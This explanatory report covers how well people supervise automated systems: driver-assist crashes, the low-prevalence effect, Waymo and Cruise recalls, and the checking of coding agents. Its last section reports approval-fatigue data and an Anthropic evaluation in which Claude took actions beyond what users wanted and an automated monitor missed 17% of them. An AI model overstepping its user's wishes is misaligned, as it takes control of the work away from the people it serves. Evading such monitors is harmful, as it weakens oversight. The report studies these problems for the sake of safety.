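Ford's system did not do this in Philadelphia. It allowed hands-free driving in a work zone, and the car was doing about 72 mph where the limit was 45. An optional feature could have adjusted the car's speed to the posted limit, but the driver did not have to use it, and it could be set to allow 20 mph over the limit, so the car could have entered the work zone at 65 mph even with the feature on. The NTSB also criticized Ford for letting drivers turn off automatic emergency braking while the automation was driving.

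Automatic enforcement fails when the car can't tell that it is outside the conditions it was designed for, as in the Tesla crashes in glare, fog or dust that federal investigators are examining.

If a car never responds to traffic lights, its driver knows to brake at every red light. Koopman says a car that stops at most red lights is arguably more dangerous, because the driver can't predict which one it will miss. He distinguishes limitations, which a driver can understand and handle comfortably, from misbehavior, such as a sudden swerve. He considers misbehavior a design defect if an ordinary driver couldn't correct it in time.

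This is good advice for simple systems, but it gets harder to follow as the software improves. A company whose car stops at 99.9% of red lights is unlikely to remove the feature, and can't tell drivers which lights the car will miss. It would have to make the feature reliable enough to need no supervision, or find another way to keep drivers checking.

### Breaks, rotation and second observers

Employers can limit how long a person watches. The half-hour decline in the vigilance experiments suggests short watches with other work in between, but it doesn't establish the right length for a particular job. After each rotation, the new supervisor needs time to get a feel for the situation, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. Rotation also doesn't change a supervisor's expectation that failures will be rare.

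A second observer can help a great deal if the two people rarely lapse at the same time. Suppose each person watches 90% of the time and catches every failure while watching. If their lapses are independent, both will be looking away 1% of the time. If they always get distracted together, for example by talking to each other, both will be looking away 10% of the time, and the second person adds nothing. The evidence from searches of medical images and similar tasks is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites one study in which having two readers reduced the effect of rarity and another in which it did not.

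The rule for combining people's opinions matters as well. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed one, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes did even worse. The arithmetic for three people shows why. If each person misses a share *m* of the targets independently, a majority misses

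*m³ + 3m²(1 − m)*

which is larger than *m* whenever *m* is above one half. For *m* = 51.1% it is 51.6%. If any one of the three could raise the alarm, the group would miss only *m³*, or 13%. But if each person wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cells, the group would flag 14% of them.

### Planted test cases

Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveler's bag and notifies the screener immediately afterwards that the threat was a test. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

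Planted cases let an employer measure misses directly, which is otherwise very hard to do. They may also improve detection. Airports that adopted the system detected more threats than airports that did not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. The size of the benefit is hard to judge because the performance data are classified.

A company that employs safety drivers could do something similar, but a planted failure on a public road could injure someone, so the company would need a test track, a simulator or a second person ready to correct the car. If a driver faces a real failure only about once in 800 shifts, planting one every five shifts would make failures seem about 160 times as frequent.

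### Experiments that make rare targets seem common

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, reports four experiments with students on whether planted cases improve the search for real targets. In the last one, students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Planted cases raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%, and the share of real targets that students missed fell from 31.3% to 25.6%. False alarms stayed below 2%. Planted cases helped whether or not students received feedback, though feedback improved their accuracy overall.

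The improvement was limited to the kinds of target that the researchers planted. In the second experiment, students who saw only planted Ts got no better at finding Os, and vice versa. Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested that this was because students looked first at items that resembled the target they had seen most often in the planted cases. They did not inspect more of each display. A safety driver who practices on cars that brake late may therefore get better at catching late braking but not sudden swerves.

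Epping and colleagues tried a different method with 290 users of an app on which people label medical images for prizes. One image in five showed a cancerous cell. The app mixed in a separate set of images with known answers and gave users feedback on them. For some users, 20% of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, and for others 50% did.

With 20%, individual users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. With 50%, they missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Where real targets are much rarer, that could be a bad trade. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent. Cutting misses from 40% to 20% catches 20 more frauds. But if false alarms rise from 3% to 10%, reviewers also stop about 7,000 more legitimate payments, or 350 for each extra fraud they catch.

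The researchers got a better result by correcting people's answers afterwards. Some users gave a probability, *p*, instead of a yes or no. The researchers used the images with known answers to fit two numbers, α and β, in the formula

*ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β*

where *f* is the corrected probability. If α is 1 and β is 1.5, for example, an answer of 30% becomes 66%, which now counts as a cancer, while 5% becomes 19%, which still doesn't. Correcting each user's answers separately made misses worse, at about 60%. But when the researchers also averaged nine people's answers and corrected the average, the group missed only about 9% of cancers and wrongly flagged about 3% of healthy cells. Simple yes-or-no votes from nine people missed 28%.

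This could suit work where known answers are available and there is time to gather several opinions, but it is no use to a driver who has two seconds to brake.

"Similarity search" instead asks people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target is present. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, with about 40 adults each, that found no detectable effect of rarity when people searched this way. But picking an item every time amounts to a false alarm on every display without a target. In a follow-up, *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore asked people to pick the most similar item and then decide whether it was a target. The effect of rarity returned at the second step. An airport screener has to make that second decision, so the method doesn't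 yet solve the practical problem.

Other researchers have changed how a computer presents its advice. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had 152 volunteers look for cancers in mammograms, 10% of which contained one. The computer's advice was right two-thirds of the time. Some volunteers saw a message only when the computer suspected a cancer, and others saw a message on every image. The wording was either definite ("Cancer Present") or tentative ("Cancer Likely").

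Volunteers missed the fewest cancers when the computer showed a definite message for suspected cancers and no message otherwise. This design produced no more false alarms than the others. One explanation is that people search less after reading "Cancer Absent" than after seeing no message. Even with this design, volunteers still missed more cancers when the computer failed to flag them. None of the volunteers were radiologists, and different people tested each design, so the ranking needs checking in clinics.

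Several more obvious remedies have failed to reduce the effect of rarity, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they haven't looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce the effect.

In the experiments with planted cases, blood cells and computer messages, targets appeared in at least 10% of images. Caruso and colleagues note that the rate in real cancer screening and baggage checks is well below 1%, and dangerous failures of a good driving system are rarer still.

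### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two people have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

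These duties have not started yet. An amending law came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the new date. The rules for AI in regulated products now start on August 2, 2028.

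Article 14 gives a sensible list of what a supervisor needs, but it sets no maximum miss rate. A company could give its staff training and a stop button without knowing how many failures they miss.

The Act mostly leaves cars to separate vehicle rules. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver control assistance systems (roughly Level 2), took effect in September 2024. It requires cars to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate their warnings if not. The EU has also required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

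The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. In March 2026 the NTSB, which can only make recommendations, asked NHTSA to require monitoring systems that count repeated short glances and can distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. NHTSA has been researching the subject and told the NTSB in 2025 that it had the expertise to write a standard on its own.

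### Who is to blame for a missed failure

Koopman argues that Level 2 status lets a manufacturer blame the human for a crash, even when the car drives much like a robotaxi. He describes a possible future in which one remote supervisor watches ten cars that have no onboard controls, and the company still calls them Level 2. He thinks it is unreasonable to hold supervisors responsible for lapses that psychologists have predicted for decades, unless the manufacturer has done something to prevent them.

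Manufacturers reply that the driver has agreed to supervise and that the equipment works as intended. According to Shepardson's report for Reuters, Ford stressed that investigators had found no defects in BlueCruise, pointed out that one of the two drivers was drunk, and said it would take the NTSB's recommendations "under serious consideration." Tesla includes the word "Supervised" in its system's name.

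Ford has a point about the drunk driver, and no monitoring system will stop every driver determined to misuse the car. Koopman accepts this, but says manufacturers should make a reasonable effort to prevent misuse they can foresee. When a manufacturer blames a crash on inattention, he would ask whether the monitoring system detected it and whether the car then reduced the risk. In San Antonio, the system issued two warnings but then classed the driver as attentive, and the car did not slow down. In Philadelphia, the system probably mistook looking at a phone for watching the road. By Koopman's test, Ford shares responsibility for both crashes.

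Although a court may still have to divide the blame for a missed failure, someone deciding whether to approve the system doesn't, because the failure does the same harm whoever is at fault.

### A checklist for judging supervision

A company can't calculate its miss rate from crash reports, which don't even include every failure that drivers missed. Ford learned of one of its two fatal crashes from a message board post and of the other from an NTSB inquiry. Tesla submitted about 85% of the Level 2 incident reports that NHTSA received from July 2021 through December 2025, which probably reflects its automatic reporting more than its drivers.

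The company should first work out what miss rate it needs. If a car has 50 dangerous failures per million miles and the target is at most three harmful events, supervisors can miss no more than 6%. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 50 staged failures without a miss, or about 80 with one miss. An assessor can then ask:

- Did the company count a failure as caught only if the supervisor finished correcting it before the time to harm ran out?
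- Were the failures unannounced, and did the car stay silent whenever it would have stayed silent on the road?
- Did the test include kinds of failure that supervisors had not practiced on?
- How often did the staged failures occur? If they were much more frequent than real ones, the true miss rate is probably higher than the measured one.
- Had the supervisors used the system for long enough to become complacent and learn the timing of its warnings?
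- Does the estimate allow for people who are tired, drunk or on the phone?
- How many needless interventions did supervisors make, and did any of them cause harm?
- Has the company repeated the test since the last major change to the software or to the supervisors' duties?
- If the miss rate is too high, will the company lower the cars' speed, restrict where they drive or take them off the road until it has fixed the problem?

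## Recovering when no driver is in the car

A driverless car has no supervisor to deal with a burst tire or a failed sensor, so it has to handle some of these problems itself within seconds. If the car has stopped and its software has detected that it is stuck, someone can help remotely within minutes. If the fault is in software that every car shares, the company has to fix it, which may take months, and then find out whether the fix worked.

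### Detecting a fault and stopping

Suppose a car's main computer fails at 65 mph. In a common arrangement, the main computer sends a short signal to a backup many times a second, and the backup takes over when the signals stop. If the switch takes a tenth of a second, the car travels about three metres before the backup has control. Gentle braking then stops the car in about ten seconds and 140 metres. Until it stops, it still needs brakes, steering, electrical power and some view of the road.

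Engineers therefore build in redundancy, so that a second part can do the job if the first one fails. The trucking company Aurora, for example, fits its latest driverless trucks with redundant steering, brakes and computers, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. One kind of sensor can also make up for the failure of another, since glare that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar. But the software has to use the right reading. In the Cruise car that ran into a bus in March 2023, the software rejected a correct lidar measurement.

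A backup makes total failure very rare if it fails independently of the main part. Suppose a brake controller and its backup each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the backup has to work for ten seconds after the main controller fails. The chance that the backup fails in those ten seconds is about one in 3.6 million, so the car would lose both about once in 36 billion hours. But suppose one in 100 of the main controller's failures has a cause that also disables the backup, such as a fault in a shared power supply or a bug in software they both run. The car would then lose both about once in a million hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would reach a million hours in about a month.

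The backup may also have failed earlier without anyone noticing. If the company tests it only every 300 hours, it will be broken about 1.5% of the time, and the car will lose both controllers about once in 670,000 hours. Testing it every ten hours reduces that to about once in 20 million hours.

Once a car detects a fault, it has to choose a minimal risk condition. Under SAE's definition, it can either stop in its lane or move out of traffic first.

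| Where the car stops | When this makes sense | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In its lane, at once | It can't see or steer reliably, or somebody may be under it | Another car hits it, or it blocks an ambulance |
| On the shoulder or at the curb | It can still see and steer | It hits somebody on the way there |
| At the next exit or a depot | The fault is minor | A second fault occurs before it arrives |

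Some cars have detected a danger and still not stopped. In late April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded section of road. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that a defect might cause its cars, on faster roads, to slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they had detected as possibly too deep to cross. Waymo removed roads with a high flood risk from its service areas while it worked on a repair, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns*.

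### When stopping does harm

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classed the crash as a side impact and started to pull over, which is often the right response to a minor collision. The car dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

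The car was in a safe enough state when it first stopped, but it moved again because it had misjudged what had happened. A human driver could also have hit the person, but would probably have realized that someone might be under the car, or at least got out to look. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software to keep them still after a crash like this one. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

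A Waymo car handled the moments after a crash better in January 2026. It hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, and she got up and walked to the curb with minor injuries. The car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. The car blocked a lane for a while, but having a person check before it moved was worth the delay.

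Stopping in the lane is a much worse choice when hundreds of cars do it at once. In December 2025, a fire knocked out power and traffic lights in part of San Francisco. According to Walford, the outage stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo cars. Head Topics reported that the cars blocked streets and delayed one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and that people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. The stopped cars were probably quite safe for anyone inside, but the delay left whoever was waiting for the emergency vehicle worse off.

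This is the kind of shared failure that Koopman and Widen worry about. An assessor who tests one car at a dark traffic light would conclude that it stops safely, but would learn nothing about how a city full of such cars would behave. San Francisco had more trouble on July 4, 2026, when gridlock left Waymo cars in need of towing. That month, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison gave developers until the end of July to stop their cars from getting in the way of emergency crews.

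### What a remote assistant can do

Waymo said after the power cut that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that they may go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

Staffing for a normal day isn't enough, because many cars can need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once an hour, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. That keeps about eight assistants busy, so a company with 12 on duty can cope. If all 1,000 cars request help at once, the same 12 people need about 42 minutes to answer them. By then, the first cars may have reached another dark traffic light and requested help again.

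Hiring enough people to handle cars' requests for help in the worst hour of the year would be expensive. A company can instead reduce the number of requests. Waymo, for example, said it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The software then makes more of the decisions without human help, so it has to be right more often.

A remote assistant can tell a stopped car that an object is only a bag, suggest a way around an obstacle or call the emergency services. A delay of several seconds does little harm as long as the car has stopped in a safe place. Delay is much more dangerous in remote driving, where the person steers and brakes. If video and commands take half a second in total to travel back and forth, the delay adds almost seven metres to the distance a car travels at 30 mph before the person's reaction takes effect, and about 15 metres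 at 65 mph. A lost connection could leave the car with no driver, so it still needs to be able to stop by itself.

Remote driving can go wrong even at low speed. A Tesla Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston when a remote operator took over, drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. At that speed, a half-second delay adds less than half a metre of travel, so the operator may not have seen the stump. According to Walford, this was the first crash that Tesla had officially classed as involving a remote operator, though two earlier incidents had also involved remote intervention. Three low-speed incidents are weak evidence of how often remote operators crash, because the number of times they took over without crashing isn't public.

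Remote assistants can also give wrong answers. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

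The car acted correctly until it asked the assistant about the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered incorrectly. If most of the buses that cars ask about turn out to be parked or have no signals on, assistants would come to expect "No" and, because of the low-prevalence effect, miss more of the active ones. A safer rule might require a second person to agree before a car passes a bus, since a wrong "No" could kill a child and a needless wait takes a minute. But this rule would also double the work during a power cut.

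### When the car doesn't ask

Remote assistance starts when the car requests it, so it doesn't help when the software makes a mistake without detecting it. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a freeway ramp as closed because their software had not recognized them.

In May, a couple riding in a Waymo robotaxi through a freeway construction zone in the San Francisco Bay Area could see the car's error. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, one of them, Elliot Slade, described construction signs, lights and police in the distance and said the car sped up. He said police chased it until it left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighborhood.

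A company can catch some of these errors by checking the car against outside information. If the highway department publishes tonight's closures, the company's computers can compare them with every car's position and alert an assistant when a car enters a closed section. Waymo's June recall included similar changes to better identify planned construction zones and allow more remote assistance when a car enters one, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

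This lets an assistant help without being asked, but only at closures on the list. The list can miss some, because crews sometimes set out cones after a crash or earlier than planned. Even with a perfect list, a car at 65 mph covers almost 300 metres in the ten seconds an assistant might need to look at the video and respond. It is better to keep the car out of the closure, which means repairing the software.

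### The school-bus repair

Waymo's school-bus fault came from a software update released in August 2025, which most of the fleet was using by mid-September. The cars had long had a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and the update changed how they predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while children were still getting on or off.

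In Atlanta on September 22, a Waymo car stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus, close to children who were getting off, and down its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after seeing a media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA judged it very likely that there had been other such incidents (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

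Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing buses. The company installed a fix in all affected cars between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The school district in Austin had counted 19 violations. In one, the car passed while a student was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

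The violations continued after the fix. By late January 2026 the district had documented 23, and it asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a repair was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. It did so because most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said every car had the fix. Waymo answered that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A query isn't a finding that the fix failed, and NHTSA has kept the number of incidents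 confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

NHTSA's reason justifies asking questions, but it doesn't show that the fix did nothing. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and about nine months of school have passed since. Even if the fix had prevented three-quarters of the incidents and the fleet hadn't grown, there would still have been slightly more incidents in the nine months after the fix than in the two months before it.

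If Waymo's claim about citations is accurate, it is fairly strong evidence that something improved. The 12 citations before and during the fix came in about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, 20 weeks of school without a citation would be practically impossible. But citations depend on a bus having a camera and on police acting on the video, and a company can also reduce them by keeping its cars away from school buses.

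The original fix may have worked and still not been enough, because it corrected only one cause, the rule about getting out of the way. In the January 12 incident, eight weeks after the fix was complete, the car stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer. No change to that rule could have prevented this. A company that fixes one cause and then announces that its cars stop for school buses is making a broader claim than its testing supports.

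### Repeated incursions into road works

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Its cars started having trouble with road works the following spring.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| After April 20 | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it deals with closures |
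| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs new software, and begins to return to freeways on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Cars enter closed lanes in eight incidents |
| November 6 | Waymo changes the software again |
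| November 9 | Three cars enter freeway lanes that cones mark as closed |
| November 11 | California's DMV bars Waymo from the state's freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files a new recall, for 4,488 vehicles |

The dates through June come from NHTSA's recall report, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* puts the return to freeways in July. The autumn incidents come from Waymo's later filing, which Wilkins (2026) describes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

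In May, some cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The June software was supposed to recognize construction zones better, slow the car down when it might be in one, and correct its priorities. In both the construction-zone and school-bus faults, a feature meant to make the car safer or more considerate sometimes overrode a more important rule.

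After California's order, Waymo stopped freeway driving in all its markets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo has no repair yet for the latest fault, so the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. This restriction of the operational design domain works immediately, but it also prevents the driverless cars from gathering new evidence about closed lanes.

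The other recall that day concerned police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on November 6.

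### How to tell whether a repair worked

Suppose a car enters a closed lane once per million freeway miles, and the company installs a repair. By the rule of three, the company needs three million freeway miles without a recurrence to show, with 95% confidence, that the repair lowered the error rate at all. Showing that it at least halved the rate takes six million such miles, and showing a reduction of at least 90% takes 30 million.

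Waymo's incidents came in groups, which makes the problem harder. Five cars drove into closures in Phoenix on April 19, and seven did in the Bay Area on May 18. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones, so seven cars in one closure are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. If incidents come in groups of five, a rate of one car per million miles means one group every five million miles.

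| What the company wants to show | Clean miles if cars fail separately | Clean miles if they fail in groups of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The repair made some difference | 3 million | 15 million |
| It at least halved the fault | 6 million | 30 million |
| It removed at least 90% of the fault | 30 million | 150 million |

A few months without incidents can therefore be misleading. The eight incidents in Waymo's November filing begin on October 1, more than three months after the cars started returning to freeways. If there were none in between, the June repair would have seemed to work all summer, though the cars might just not have come across an arrangement of cones that it couldn't handle.

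One new incident doesn't prove that a repair was useless, either. A repair that halved how often the fault occurs would still leave only about a 22% chance of driving three million miles without an incident. The regulators' case against Waymo is stronger because there were eight incidents in about five weeks, then three more just after another change.

Driving on public roads is an impractical way to test for even rarer faults. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise estimated that its old software could cause a crash with a similar risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Showing that the new software was any better would have taken 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash, and Cruise's driverless cars had covered only a few million miles in total.

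Counting encounters is more useful than counting miles, because most miles contain no road works. For example, if Waymo's cars had 3,000 school-bus encounters a week and received 1.7 citations, that would be about one citation per 1,750 encounters. By the rule of three, about 5,250 encounters without a violation would show an improvement, which is less than two weeks of driving. The 3,000 is a guess at what Waymo meant by "thousands", and somebody would have to check the video of every encounter. Waymo could therefore have learned quite soon that its school-bus fix was incomplete, and the cameras on Austin's buses did show this within weeks.

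Freeway closures are much rarer, but a company can create them. It can set out cones on a test track in hundreds of arrangements, or replay recordings of past incidents in a simulator to see what the new software would do. If the old software failed at one closure in 100, the new version would have to handle 300 without an error to show that it is better. But engineers will mostly build closures they have already thought of, so software that passed every test based on the ramp signs in Phoenix might still have driven between the cones in the Bay Area.

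Waymo is also still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and these drives include closures that the company did not stage. Its count of failures on these drives should include those the specialists corrected.

### A low injury rate and a freeway ban

Waymo answers its critics by pointing to its overall record, which includes 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Potter reported that the company stressed that nobody was hurt in the recent freeway incidents and called them "largely isolated". Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a company statement describing the November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

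The DMV objected that the cars kept entering zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", and that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). It did not dispute the injury record.

Both can be right, partly because they concern different roads. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways. But even on the same roads, a good average could hide a rare fault. Suppose a car enters a closed lane once in a million miles, and one incursion in 100 seriously injures a worker. That adds 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's published rate would double from 0.01 to 0.02 but still be about 90% below the human benchmark of 0.21, so the average would barely reveal the new danger to road workers.

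The lack of injuries so far is only mildly reassuring. The November filing lists 11 incidents, and even if they were independent, that is too few to rule out that about one in four such incidents would hurt somebody.

Some researchers dispute Waymo's injury record. Walford reported that a program at Hunter College in New York calculated Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths to be 1.5 times that of New York City's taxi and ride-hailing drivers. Professional drivers are a fair standard for a robotaxi, but Waymo's record comes from driving elsewhere, so the comparison with people driving in the same neighborhoods as Waymo is more convincing. NPR noted that two independent analyses, by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

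Human drivers also pass school buses. Six vehicles passed the bus in Austin on January 12, and only one was Waymo's. Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this. That comparison is a reasonable way to judge how much extra danger the fault caused, but it is a poor reason to leave the fault alone, because Waymo can correct all its cars with one update, which nobody can do for human drivers.

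A ban could also cause injuries, because some people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will go with a human driver instead, and Waymo's cars may be safer there overall. Nobody has published the freeway comparison that would settle this. The DMV's order still allows Waymo to operate on surface streets, where the evidence for its safety is good and it gives more than half a million rides a week. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV hasn't set a date for its decision.

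## Supervising coding and business agents

People who review an agent's work usually have far more time than drivers do. A code change can wait until someone reads it, and a company can hold a payment overnight. If drivers missed errors only because they had two seconds to react, reviewers should catch nearly all of an agent's errors.

### Programmers with time to look

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed two rounds of three short tasks with a coding agent. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed. Participants could submit code only after it passed automatic checks. The solutions with silent defects passed, but the instructions had explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code,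 run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they moved on when satisfied.

They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so an employer could not have used their confidence ratings to find the bad work.

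Few of the misses were due to laziness. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The table sorts all 71 tasks by how far participants got.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
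| --- | --- |
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most participants who failed had not worked out what might be wrong, and extra time doesn't necessarily help with that. Participants spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8), but they presumably spent part of that time fixing it. Skill seems to matter more. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

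Participants saw their results after the first round, and the share they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks in the second round were better targeted but no more frequent, and one participant had begun to suspect a trap.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. This looks like automation complacency returning after a single success. The evidence is weak, because those 11 cases came from only six people, and a true rate as high as 41% could produce one fix in 11. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Over the whole experiment, people did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure.

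The agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks in this experiment, and half of those defects were silent. People would probably miss a larger share if the agent were wrong only once in 1,000 tasks. But participants had little at stake, and a programmer whose own product might break would perhaps look harder. The 39% is therefore a poor forecast for any particular workplace, but it is good evidence that having time to look isn't enough.

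People checking other kinds of AI work also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They changed their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Noticing an error therefore seldom led them to change their ratings, although keeping one's own rating can be the right response to bad advice.

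### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. A user who answers hundreds of these requests in a day may stop paying close attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported a figure of 97%.

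Most requests from agents are harmless, so a supervisor may be right to approve nearly all of them. Planting dangerous commands among the requests is a better test of supervision. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. A good agent would make far fewer dangerous requests than one in every few dozen, but this test is much closer to real work than an experiment in which most of the code is faulty.

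Anthropic also ran an automated check on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them (89%), including all but six of those the testers had refused. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 (89.6%), so the testers added about half a percentage point to what the check blocked alone.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, on code that wasn't theirs. In an earlier evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of these misses, the check identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice makes sense only if such reviews are rare enough for people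 to take them seriously, because a person who has already approved 50 requests provides little protection.

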